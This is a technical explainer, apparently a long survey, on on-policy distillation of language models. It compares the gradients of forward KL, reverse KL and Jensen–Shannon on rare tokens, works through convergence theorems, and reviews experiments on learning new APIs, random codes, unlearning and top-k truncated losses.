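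This works at any prefix, including one that the student wrote. The student could write a response while the teacher samples one token at each position as a label, with the student's own tokens forming the text. This method would be on-policy and compute its loss from a single token per position, but on average it would still push D up as hard as the full-vocabulary sum.

In principle, the student's own samples can also produce forward KL's gradient. Liu and colleagues write the gradient of forward KL towards a fixed reference model as an average over the student's samples, with each sample weighted by the reference model's probability divided by the student's. With the example's teacher as the reference, D's weight is 500. Once in 1,000 draws, D's logit would jump by about 500, and the average over all draws would be the correct +0.499. No training run could use an update that large, so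 in practice a method that relies on the student's samples can't raise a token like D as forward KL would. On average, both divergences give policy gradients, but they differ in the score they give each sample.

Strauss and colleagues prove this for a broad family, the $f$-divergences, which includes forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. At a fixed prefix, every member of the family changes a token's logit by

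$$s(v)\left[\text{score}(v) - \text{average score over the student's draws}\right]$$

For forward KL, the score is $t(v)/s(v)$, which averages to one, so multiplying out gives $t(v) - s(v)$. For reverse KL, the score is $\log(t(v)/s(v))$. The student's probability multiplies the bracket in both cases. The forward-KL score grows as fast as $1/s(v)$, which cancels this factor, but the reverse-KL score grows only logarithmically. Each time the student's probability for D halves, the forward-KL score doubles, so the product of the two stays at 0.5. The reverse-KL score grows by only 0.69, from 6.2 to 6.9, so its product with the student's probability nearly halves.

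### How a large disagreement can leave a tiny gradient

So far, this has been about one token's logit. Strauss and colleagues also ask how large the whole gradient is, which they measure with the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values over all logits. The formula above makes this easy to find. Each logit's gradient is the student's probability times the distance between a score and the average score, so adding up the absolute values gives the mean absolute deviation of the score over the student's draws:

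$$\|\nabla_z\|_1 = p(c) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{v \sim s}\left|\,\text{score}(v) - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim s}[\text{score}(u)]\,\right|$$

The factor $p(c)$ is the probability that the student writes the prefix $c$. It is the same for all the divergences, and the rest of this section sets it to one.

For forward KL, the formula reduces to the sum of $|s(v) - t(v)|$. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The norm of the forward-KL gradient is therefore twice the total variation distance, so at any prefix the student visits, the gradient is zero only when the student matches the teacher there.

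For reverse KL, the gradient norm depends on how much the log ratio varies across the tokens that the student draws. If the student draws almost nothing but A, the log ratio hardly varies, however little probability the teacher gives A. This happens, for example, when the student gives A 99.97% and each other token 0.01%, while the teacher gives D 97% and each other token 1%.

| | First student | Student almost certain of A |
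|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Gradient norm, forward KL | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| Gradient norm, reverse KL | 0.160 | 0.0064 |
| Gradient norm, Jensen–Shannon | 0.041 | 0.0018 |

The second student is much further from its teacher, and its reverse KL is larger too, at 4.6 compared with 0.78. But its reverse-KL gradient is 25 times smaller, so the loss is almost flat. Strauss and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, there is a student and teacher whose total variation distance is within ε of the maximum and whose reverse-KL gradient is smaller than ε.

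The gradient also vanishes with a verifier when every answer in a group earns the same reward. Here the rewards come from a teacher and differ from token to token, but a student that always writes A always earns the same reward. The gradient also nearly vanishes if the student splits its probability equally between A and B and the teacher gives both the same tiny probability, because both tokens then earn the same reward.

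A tiny gradient doesn't necessarily mean slow learning. Strauss and colleagues note that training may still escape such a region easily, so they bound the learning time separately. The Adam optimiser can also partly make up for gradients that are small everywhere, because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. But it doesn't rescale each token's gradient separately, so a prefix with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with prefixes that have large ones.

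### Why Jensen–Shannon shares the weakness

The Jensen–Shannon divergence looks like a natural compromise. It compares the student and the teacher with their midpoint, $m(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s(v) + t(v))$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, m)$$

The formula contains one divergence weighted by the teacher and one weighted by the student, so one might expect a gradient about halfway between forward and reverse KL. It turns out to be

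$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{JS}}{\partial z_v} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s(v)\left[\log \frac{s(v)}{m(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, m)\right]$$

This is half the reverse-KL gradient, with the midpoint in place of the teacher. It has no separate term for the teacher-weighted half of the formula. The student affects that half only through the midpoint, and the derivatives through the midpoint in both halves add up to the same constant for every token. That constant drops out because the student's probabilities must sum to one.

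In the example, the midpoint gives D a probability of 25%, still about 250 times the student's. But $s(v)$ still multiplies the score, and the score is again a logarithm, so it doesn't cancel $s(v)$. One step raises D's logit by 0.003, less than half as much as reverse KL does. The other changes are −0.013 for A, −0.007 for B and +0.018 for C, so C again gets the largest increase.

The midpoint does fix the opposite problem in reverse KL, where a token that the teacher rejects completely can produce an enormous update. Since $m(v)$ is at least half of $s(v)$, the ratio $s(v)/m(v)$ never exceeds 2. Jensen–Shannon therefore limits the gradient on tokens that the student overuses, but it doesn't help with tokens that the student leaves out.

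Averaging the two losses has a different effect from averaging the two distributions. The gradient of an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL is the average of their gradients, so D's logit rises by 0.253, which is half of forward KL's push plus a negligible contribution from reverse KL. Strauss and colleagues offer this as a reason to prefer such mixtures to Jensen–Shannon, even though both lie "between" the two divergences.

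### Do the gradients predict what happens in training?

These formulas describe logits at one prefix. In a real network, prefixes share weights, and the optimiser, the learning rate and the choice of prefixes also affect training, so experiments are needed to tell whether the differences persist.

Piskorz and colleagues distilled teachers based on Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, independently varying the KL direction, the source of the prefixes and the learning rate. Average accuracy across the three tasks stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. The best reverse-KL setting nearly matched forward KL, but reverse KL was much more sensitive to the choice of learning rate and prefixes.

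They trace this to the size of the gradients. Each forward-KL gradient stays between −1 and 1, so a small change in the mix of prefixes changes the overall update only slightly, as long as the network's logits don't respond too sharply to its weights. Reverse-KL gradients have no such bound, so a single prefix where the teacher gives very low probability to the student's most likely token can dominate an update. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, they generated prefixes from blends of the teacher and student, including some that exaggerated the differences between the two models in either direction. Accuracy stayed above 80% for every blend with forward KL but varied widely with reverse KL, which at the lower learning rate did best with prefixes that favoured the student's choices.

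The main experiments used gradient clipping, which scales an update down when it gets too large. When Piskorz and colleagues turned clipping off, reverse KL got substantially worse while forward KL kept working, even at larger learning rates, as one would expect if reverse KL sometimes produces oversized gradients. When they replaced the full-vocabulary sums with single sampled tokens, forward KL was still robust and reverse KL was still brittle. This fits the equivalence above, in which the number of tokens in the sum affects the noise and the KL direction affects the weighting. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the answers were short.

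The more robust loss does not always perform better. Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Before distillation, the students solved 13% and 23% of the test problems, respectively. Reverse KL matched or beat forward KL with every teacher, and its lead grew with teacher size.

They also looked at which tokens gained the most probability. Under reverse KL, these were mostly tokens that were already likely under the student. Under forward KL, they were often tokens that started with low probability, especially with the larger teacher. This matches the two gradients and shows that their weighting persists in networks with shared weights. Strauss and colleagues suggest that it also explains the accuracy gap, because forward KL pushes a small student to copy reasoning steps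 that it can't follow through. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the token pattern and the accuracy gap occur together.

If forward KL suits missing knowledge and reverse KL suits unreliable knowledge, one could choose between them for each problem. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this by sampling eight answers per problem from the student and the teacher before training. With a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the method applied forward KL to the 23% of problems that the teacher sometimes solved and the student never did. It applied reverse KL to the 54% that the student sometimes solved, but less often than the teacher, and skipped the rest.

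It achieved the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared at all three student sizes, but its results were more mixed on whether at least one of several attempts succeeded. The full method also selects which positions in a response to train on, and in their ablations both that selection and the choice of KL contributed to the gains, so the result only partly supports choosing the divergence by problem. Chen, Shao and colleagues treat the gradient at a fixed prefix only as a motivation for their loss. Forward KL can raise the probability of the right token after a prefix that the student wrote, but if that prefix already contains a mistake, the right next token may not be enough to reach a correct answer.

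## How long does it take to learn a token the student almost never generates?

A small gradient can grow during training, so comparing how long forward and reverse KL take to learn a rare token requires tracking the token's probability from step to step. In the simplest case, the number of steps grows with $\ln(1/p_0)$ for forward KL and almost as fast as $1/p_0$ for reverse KL, where $p_0$ is the token's starting probability.

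### One rare token, step by step

Shrink the vocabulary to two tokens, D and "not D", and let training change their logits directly. The student gives D a probability of $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$. The difference between the two logits is the log-odds of D, $x = \ln(p/(1-p))$. Each step moves the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so the log-odds moves twice as far as D's logit. With step size $\eta$, the gradients from the last section give

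$$\text{forward KL: } \Delta x = 2\eta\,(q - p) \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL: } \Delta x = 2\eta\, p(1-p)\,(x_T - x)$$

where $x_T$ is the teacher's log-odds for D.

While D is rare, forward KL raises its log-odds by about $2\eta q$ per step, however small $p$ is. The log-odds starts near $\ln p_0$, so D stays rare for about $\ln(1/p_0)/(2\eta q)$ steps. Making D a thousand times rarer at the start adds only about $3.5/(\eta q)$ steps, whatever the value of $p_0$.

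Under reverse KL, $p$ multiplies the step, so the log-odds hardly changes at first. Each doubling of $p$ takes about half as long as the one before, so nearly all the training time goes into the first few doublings. If the teacher gives the token 50% probability, learning it takes roughly $1/(2\eta\, p_0 \ln(1/p_0))$ steps.

The table shows how many steps of size 0.01 the student needs to raise D's probability to 25% when the teacher gives D 50%. The last column replaces the teacher with a verifier that gives D a reward of 1 and everything else 0. That column uses the exact average of the policy gradient, so it leaves out sampling noise.

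| D's starting probability | Forward KL | Equal mixture of forward and reverse KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 430 | 620 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 5,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 660 | 1,100 | 9,000 | 23,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,400 | 2,400 | 3.9 million | 8.6 million | 50 million |

The scale of the verifier column is arbitrary, since doubling the reward would halve every entry, but the growth down the column doesn't depend on that scale. From the top row to the bottom, D becomes 10,000 times rarer, and the time to learn it roughly triples under forward KL, rises about 2,500-fold under reverse KL, and rises nearly 10,000-fold with the verifier.

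All four distillation losses have the same optimum here, the teacher's 50%, and all eventually reach it. The vanishing gradient makes the student learn D more slowly under reverse KL, but it doesn't change the end result.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning theory

Theorists first encountered this problem in the verifier's setting, with softmax policy gradients. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) analyses the case where gradients are exact and logits can be adjusted freely. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved that this method converges to the best policy. The 2020 paper proves that after $n$ steps, the shortfall in expected reward is at most a constant divided by $n$.

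In the two-token case, the $1/n$ rate describes the end of training, when D is already likely and the factor $1-p$ makes the steps small. The delay at the start, when D is still unlikely, appears only in the constant. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) points out that the bound still allows an enormous number of steps. It cites a hardness result by Li and colleagues confirming that progress can become unreasonably slow when the policy gives the best action a probability close to zero.

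Agarwal and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the log barrier, which penalises probabilities near zero by adding a bonus proportional to the average logarithm of all the action probabilities. With a suitable strength, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Up to a constant, the average logarithm is the negative of the forward KL from a uniform distribution, so the remedy in effect adds a forward KL term with a uniform teacher. Its push on a rare action therefore doesn't shrink with that action's probability.

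### The theorem for distillation

Strauss and colleagues extend the comparison to distillation with any vocabulary size $|V|$. Their theorem assumes that the student's logits are free parameters and that training uses gradient descent on the exact loss, with a step size of at most 1. It also assumes that the student keeps reaching the prefix with a probability of at least $\gamma$, and that $p_0$ is small enough. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the student's probability for the token comes within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's. Then

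$$\text{reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon: } T \ge C_1 \cdot \frac{p_0^{-1/(1+\ln(|V|-1))}}{\ln(1/p_0)}$$

$$\text{forward KL, equal mixture: } T \le C_2 \cdot \ln(1/p_0)$$

The constants may depend on the vocabulary size, the step size, $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ and the smallest probability the teacher gives any token. With two tokens, the exponent is $-1$ and the lower bound grows like $1/(p_0\ln(1/p_0))$, which matches the reverse-KL column of the table.

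To prove the lower bound, Strauss and colleagues sort the tokens by their starting logits and find a large gap that separates a likely group from an unlikely group containing the token to be learned. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon scale each token's logit update by its probability, so the logits of the whole unlikely group rise very slowly. Until those increases add up to about 0.35, the group's total probability stays tiny and the updates stay small. Dividing 0.35 by the largest possible total update per step gives the minimum number of steps.

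They track a group of tokens because other rare tokens can speed up the learning of a given one. Suppose the student gives nearly all its probability to one token, one in a million to a second and one in a billion to a third, while the teacher gives all three equal probability. Reverse KL learns the second token first. Each step leaves the sum of the logits unchanged, so the top token's logit falls by about 6.9 and the second's rises by the same amount, until the two are equal. The third token's logit has hardly moved, but because the top token's logit is now much lower, the third token's probability has risen from one in a billion to about one in two million. A longer series of tokens with progressively lower probabilities could help more, which is why the exponent shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

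This makes the guarantee very weak for a real vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, the exponent is about $-0.077$, so making a token's starting probability a million times smaller raises the lower bound less than threefold. The explicit form of the theorem also requires $p_0$ to be below about $10^{-140}$ at that vocabulary size. The theorem proves that the two kinds of loss differ in principle, but we can't use it to predict how long a real model takes to learn a token that starts with a probability of one in a thousand.

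The assumption about $\gamma$ also matters because forward KL can raise a rare token's probability quickly only at prefixes the student reaches. The explicit upper bound is proportional to $1/\gamma$.

Sequence-level reverse KL, which also counts later disagreement, has a lower bound of the same form as token-level reverse KL. It can also make a token rare that wasn't rare before training. Strauss and colleagues analyse a task in which the student goes left or right $L$ times and only the path that always goes left is correct. The teacher almost always goes left, but after a wrong first move it chooses at random, like the untrained student. Because the two models agree after the wrong move, the future agreement bias favours that move. A single update lowers the probability of the correct first move from 50% to almost zero, and recovery takes a number of steps exponential in $L^2$. Token-level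 losses never lower that probability, and they solve the task in about $L \ln L$ steps.

### Names and codes the student has never seen

To test the theory on a real network, Strauss and colleagues needed tokens that were necessary but very unlikely under the student. They collected 96 functions and other programming interfaces (APIs) from 14 Python libraries, all first released between October 2024 and April 2025. Ten of these were renamed or newly public versions of existing code. A language model wrote five short programs for each API, giving 480 prompts in total. Each prompt stops just before the API's name, after a comment that describes what the next line should do.

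The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, which came out in September 2024, before any of the APIs were released. The teacher was Qwen3-8B-Base fine-tuned on the 480 completed programs, and it named the correct API 94% of the time. The student trained for 900 steps with forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. The comparison uses the 93 prompts, covering 26 APIs, where the student initially gave the first token of the correct name a probability of at most 0.001.

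Forward KL and the mixture quickly brought the student up to the teacher's success rate. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon were much slower.

Missed samples can't explain this gap. All four losses summed over the full vocabulary, so each included the correct token whether or not the student sampled it. The first token of the name comes directly after the prompt, so every rollout also included the prefix where the student needed that token. Even so, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon were slow to raise the first token's probability.

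The result measures how fast the student learned the training prompts, not whether it could use the APIs in new programs. All four losses shared one learning rate, and Piskorz and colleagues found reverse KL sensitive to that choice, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Still, the theorem doesn't cover shared weights or Adam-type optimisers, and the gap appeared with both.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* separates the choice of divergence from the source of the prefix, using facts that no model could guess: a document that lists 64 keys, each with a random code. The teacher is the base model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. After training, the student has to recall the codes. The experiment varies the length of the codes and the size of their alphabet, since a larger alphabet makes each correct symbol less likely under the student.

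In an easy setting, both forward-KL runs reached their ceiling within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL runs were still improving at step 400. With code length fixed, reverse KL increasingly failed to learn as the alphabet grew, while forward KL stayed at its ceiling. Using prefixes from the student or the teacher made little difference here, so the main obstacle was reverse KL's weighting of tokens.

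For codes longer than a few dozen tokens, recall with forward KL collapsed when the student wrote the prefixes but stayed near its maximum when the prefixes were correct. If the code is ABCD and the student starts with X, every later position trains on a prefix that begins with X, so the student gets no practice at continuing from A, AB or ABC and has to learn the code from front to back. In the theorem's terms, $\gamma$ is tiny at the later positions. Length had an effect beyond making the codes less probable. Two sets of codes were almost equally improbable under the untrained model, but training on student-written prefixes failed only on the set with 64 tokens per code, not the one with 23.

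A less direct test comes from unlearning, which trains a model to stop revealing particular facts. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the model, instructed not to reveal the facts, as the teacher. Some of these teachers are weak. They refuse when they write the whole answer, but if the student has begun to state the fact, they give low probability to its first few tokens and then favor continuing. Most of the useful signal is therefore in the opening tokens, where the student has to learn to refuse.

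Pang and colleagues measured how much the student's answers overlapped with the facts it should have forgotten, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weak teacher, the overlap on Llama2-7B was 0.74 after training with reverse KL and 0.04 with forward KL. On Qwen3-8B, it was 0.55 with reverse KL and 0.003 with forward KL. After they fine-tuned the teacher to object throughout the answer, the overlap fell to about 0.003 on both models with either divergence.

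This fits the theory if refusals start out rare under the student, but the evidence is mixed. When Pang and colleagues trained on only the first token, forward KL kept its advantage on Llama2-7B (0.45 against 0.92) but lost it on Qwen3-8B (0.29 against 0.27). The strong-teacher runs also began from a different student, because the fine-tuned teacher was the student's starting point.

### When the student can already do the task

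Strauss and colleagues' experiment on the MATH problems, described in the last section, gave the opposite ranking. These are the students' accuracies on 500 test problems, averaged over three runs.

| Student and loss | 4B teacher | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, forward KL | 49.9% | 49.6% | 48.8% | 47.5% |
| 0.6B, reverse KL | 51.6% | 51.6% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
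| 1.7B, forward KL | 66.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| 1.7B, reverse KL | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 67.0% |

With larger teachers, reverse KL's lead over forward KL grows from 1.7 to 4.0 points for the smaller student and from 0.6 to 2.3 points for the larger one. The 0.6-point lead is about the size of the variation between runs. Reverse KL doesn't improve much with larger teachers, so the lead grows mainly because forward KL gets worse. The 14B and 32B teachers are more accurate than the other two, so poor teachers don't explain the decline.

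The two experiments are consistent. With eight attempts per problem, the two untrained students solved 53% and 70% of the test problems at least once, so they mostly needed to produce correct solutions more reliably. A mathematical solution can also take several forms, so a student can often avoid the teacher's unusual wording or reasoning steps, but it has to generate an API's name exactly.

The student learns new names slowly under reverse KL, which is a drawback. But if Strauss and colleagues are right that forward KL makes a small student copy reasoning it can't carry through, the same slowness is useful here because it limits that copying.

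### Mixing the divergences and switching between them

Adding forward KL to reverse KL, even with a small weight, speeds up the learning of rare tokens. In the two-token example, a token that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches 25% in about 9,600 steps when forward KL has a tenth of the weight, compared with 3.9 million steps with reverse KL alone.

Another reason to mix forward and reverse KL is to keep the student's output varied. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher, whether the student or the teacher wrote the prefixes. The choice of divergence had two to three times as much effect as the source of the prefixes. Zhao and colleagues found that reverse KL alone gave strong accuracy but quickly reduced entropy and lengthened responses, while forward KL alone was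 stable but least accurate. A mixture weighted towards forward KL kept most of reverse KL's accuracy, and sometimes slightly exceeded it, with higher entropy and steadier lengths. They therefore recommend much more forward KL to maintain variety than the two-token example needs for fast learning.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled-token reverse KL as its base loss. Where the teacher is uncertain, with entropy above 0.8 (about 15–20% of positions), it adds a forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. The forward KL is there because ordinary on-policy distillation left the student with too few uncertain positions. Only 6.8% of the student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% for the teacher.

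On six mathematics benchmarks, adding forward KL at selected positions raised the average share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 percentage points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. About two thirds of the 5.1-point gain comes from seven problems in three small competition sets, so that result is less reliable than its size suggests. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the choice of positions made only a modest difference. Adding forward KL at every position did nearly as well on most measures, although adding it at a random fifth of positions did worse.

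The method also misses the rare tokens that Strauss and colleagues' theorem is about, because teacher uncertainty shows where several continuations are acceptable, not where the student lacks a fact. In the Canberra example, the teacher's entropy is only about 0.17, so the forward term stays off, and a student that almost never writes "Canberra" has to learn it from reverse KL alone.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* bases the switch on disagreement between the two models instead. At each position it computes the forward KL, $\kappa$, and turns it into a gate between 0 and 1:

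$$g = 1 - e^{-\kappa/\tau}$$

The loss gives forward KL a weight of $g$ and reverse KL a weight of $1-g$, and $\tau$ controls how much disagreement it takes to raise $g$. For Canberra, $\kappa$ is about 6.1, so a $\tau$ of 2 would give forward KL 95% of the weight. The gate also mixes the teacher into the sampling, so the next token is more likely to come from the teacher where the models disagree. This addresses the ABCD problem, because the student trains on correct prefixes that it couldn't yet write. As the student learns, $\kappa$ falls and the method returns to ordinary on-policy distillation.

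The main test of the method was teaching models the contents of scientific papers, with 20 documents per benchmark and a separate training run for each. The score measures word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.15 before training and 0.76 with the paper in its prompt. Without the paper, it scored 0.39 after ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL and 0.56 after the adaptive method. Forward KL on freshly generated teacher text, without the gate, reached 0.52. Letting the teacher write the text and weight the tokens throughout therefore produced about three quarters of the adaptive method's improvement over ordinary on-policy distillation. The gate accounts for at most the remaining 0.04, measured with a single random seed.

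## What limits the reach of a full-vocabulary loss in practice?

In theory, a full-vocabulary forward KL strongly raises the probability of every token the teacher favours, including tokens the student has never generated. This effect is limited in practice because the loss acts only at prefixes that come up in training, and because many training programs sum over only a few tokens, or even one, instead of the whole vocabulary.

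### Later tokens have to wait for earlier ones

When the student generates the training text, the expected gradient at a prefix is proportional to the probability that the student generates that prefix. Forward KL can immediately raise the probability of an unlikely next token, but it can't train the student on what comes after that token until the student starts to generate it.

Suppose the right answer is D followed by E. The student gives D a probability of 1 in 1,000 and E the same probability after D, while the teacher gives each 50%. With steps of size 0.01, as in the last section, forward KL raises D to 25% in about 660 steps. During those steps, the student generates D so rarely that E gets the equivalent of only 40 steps of training, and E takes about 2,000 steps to reach 25%. If the teacher generated the text instead, half of it would contain D from the start, and E would reach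 25% in about 1,300 steps. Each additional token adds to the delay, which is why the student in the last section failed to learn 64-token codes from its own prefixes.

Training could also steer the student towards better prefixes, but most on-policy distillation drops the part of the gradient that would do this. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* estimates the dropped part at 20 checkpoints in each of three runs with teachers larger than the student. In the paper's idealised model of training, the loss stops falling if the dropped part opposes the update strongly enough. The estimates met this condition at 1 checkpoint in the coding run and at 8 and 7 checkpoints in the two mathematics runs. They are noisy, but they suggest that a shift to worse prefixes can cancel out the student's improvements at its current ones.

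Dropping this part does limit the noise, though. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that the worst-case bound on the gradient's variance grows with the fourth power of the response length with this part included, but only with the square without it.

### The teacher's advice on text it wouldn't write

The teacher's probabilities may be a poor guide even at prefixes the student does reach. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and a text that has gone wrong is likely to continue badly. Fu and colleagues give an example in which the student kept repeating itself and the teacher gave high probability to the repeated tokens, so the loss barely penalised the loop. Summing over the full vocabulary wouldn't help, because the teacher's distribution favours continuing the loop.

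In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the teacher's advantage fades. They collected student solutions of more than 16,000 tokens to mathematics problems, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. Very long solutions have often gone wrong, so the advantage may fade more slowly in typical solutions.

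The same researchers trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters at six limits on response length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, the student and teacher suddenly diverged late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's entropy rose first at the ends of responses, then spread towards the beginning.

The teacher's guidance is much better in shorter responses. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested this without training the student. They had the student, Qwen3-1.7B, write solutions and looked for forks, positions where the student and the teacher give the highest probability to different next tokens. At some forks they replaced the student's token with the teacher's most probable one and had the student continue from there.

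The student alone solved 28.4% of the problems, and the teacher alone solved 76.9%. Replacing the token at about 90% of forks raised the student's score to 74.5%. Only about 25 replacements per solution, made where the reverse KL was largest, raised it to about 54%. The student's unassisted solutions averaged about 1,300 tokens, a length at which Li, Zuo and colleagues also found a large advantage for the teacher.

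A single correct token does much less. Li, Hou and colleagues took 40 failed solutions to ten problems that the teacher always solved and the student never did. The student succeeded 9.9% of the time when it continued from a fork on its own, and 11.3% when the teacher first supplied one token. The gain was about 3 percentage points when the teacher wrote 16 tokens, 17 points when it wrote 128, and 80 points when it finished the solution. The choice of problems makes these gains larger than they would be on average. Even so, they show why raising the probability of the right token at one prefix may not be enough, since the student also has to be able to continue correctly from there.

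### Warming up on teacher text

One remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's solutions before starting on-policy distillation. The student then generates more of the prefixes that the teacher would generate, so it trains more on continuing them, and the teacher's token distributions are better targets at those prefixes.

Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 solutions from Qwen3-4B and then distilled on about 30,000 further problems. Throughout distillation, this student stayed ahead of one that had not been fine-tuned. In *D²-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) tested the released models on three sets of competition problems (AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23) and also ran on-policy distillation without the fine-tuning. Average accuracy was 14.2% with distillation alone, 17.4% with fine-tuning alone and 20.8% with both. Fine-tuning added 200,000 solutions to the training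 data, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from better prefixes.

A warm-up doesn't always help. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* reports results for two other student–teacher pairs. Final accuracy was 40.2% with fine-tuning before distillation and 42.7% without it in one pair, and 22.6% with it and 22.7% without it in the other. Both students had already been post-trained, whereas Li, Zuo and colleagues started from a base model. A base model's text probably differs more from the teacher's, so a warm-up would have more to correct, but these experiments don't isolate that factor.

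One easier way to bring the prefixes closer to the teacher's is to change the prompt, which is part of every prefix. Li, Zuo and colleagues improved accuracy on all three benchmarks just by rewording the instructions to match those used in the teacher's training.

Fu and colleagues generate rollouts with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens and so avoids some of the odd prefixes they lead to. This also keeps a rare token like D out of every rollout, so the student can't be trained on what follows D until the loss has made D likely enough for top-p sampling to include it.

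### Which tokens a shortened sum can raise

A full-vocabulary loss needs a lot of memory. For a response of 7,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, storing one model's probabilities at four bytes each takes 4.2 gigabytes, unless the program works through the response in pieces. Storing the probabilities of only 16 tokens per position takes about 450 kilobytes, and storing one per position takes 28 kilobytes.

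The sampled-token loss saves memory but adds noise. Over many draws, it still includes any token the student might write. A top-k loss removes most of the noise from sampling tokens but ignores the teacher's preferences among tokens outside its set, so it matters whether the set contains the student's top k tokens or the teacher's.

In the four-token example, the student gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4.9% and 0.1%, and the teacher gives them 30%, 10%, 10% and 50%. With k = 2, the student's set is A and B, and the teacher's is D and A. The table shows the loss and how one step of size 1 changes D's logit. Reverse KL on two tokens renormalises both models' probabilities (rescales them to sum to one within the set), while forward KL on two tokens renormalises only the teacher's.

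| Loss | Tokens in the sum | Value of the loss | Change in D's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, full vocabulary | All four | 0.78 | +0.007 |
| Reverse KL, student's top 2 | A, B | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Reverse KL, teacher's top 2 | A, D | 0.97 | +0.010 |
| Forward KL, full vocabulary | All four | 2.83 | +0.499 |
| Forward KL, teacher's top 2 | A, D | 3.79 | +0.624 |

The loss over the student's top 2 tokens, A and B, is almost zero, even though the teacher assigns half its probability to D. The loss compares only how each model splits its probability between A and B, which is about 74 to 26 for the student and 75 to 25 for the teacher.

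Using the teacher's top 2 tokens includes D in the sum, but under reverse KL the student's tiny probability for D still keeps the gradient on D's logit small. D's logit rises substantially only when the loss combines the teacher's set with forward KL. The target for D is then too high, because renormalising the teacher's probabilities over the set raises it from 50% to 62.5%. This distortion is small when the set holds nearly all of the teacher's probability.

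Li, Hou and colleagues looked for this blind spot in a real training run that used reverse KL on the student's top 16 tokens. They call a fork blind if the teacher's top token is not among those 16. By the end of training, the student had switched to the teacher's top token at 14.6% of the blind forks and 37.0% of the other forks.

Truncation may not explain the whole difference. A token outside the student's top 16 usually starts with a very low probability, so full-vocabulary reverse KL would hardly have changed that probability either. At the blind forks where the student did learn the teacher's choice, something other than an initial direct push must have helped. The shared weights may have carried over what the student learned at other prefixes, or the token may have entered the top 16 as competing tokens became less likely.

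### The term that moves probability into the set

When a loss computes reverse KL over only the teacher's top k tokens, renormalising the student's probabilities over that set changes where the loss is lowest. Without renormalisation, each token contributes $s \log(s/t)$, where $s$ and $t$ are its probabilities under the student and the teacher. This is lowest at $s = t/e$, not at $s = t$. The student can therefore minimise the loss by giving each token in the set only about 37% of the teacher's probability and moving the rest outside the set, where the loss ignores it. This may be why Fu and colleagues saw training collapse quickly when they removed the renormalisation.

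Renormalising the student closes this loophole but opens another, because the loss no longer depends on how much probability the student gives to tokens outside the set. Fang and colleagues avoid both problems by using forward KL with the student's ordinary probabilities. Let $S$ be the set, $q$ a target distribution that is zero outside $S$, $\pi(S)$ the total probability the student gives to $S$, and $\pi_S$ the student's distribution renormalised within $S$. For a token $v$ in $S$, $\pi(v) = \pi(S)\,\pi_S(v)$. Putting this into the forward KL gives

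$$\sum_{v \in S} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{\pi(S)\,\pi_S(v)} = -\log \pi(S) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

because $q$ sums to one within $S$. The term $-\log \pi(S)$ falls as the student moves probability into the set, and the KL term falls as it divides that probability in the right proportions. If the program renormalises the student, $-\log \pi(S)$ disappears, and the loss can reach zero while the student still writes B most of the time.

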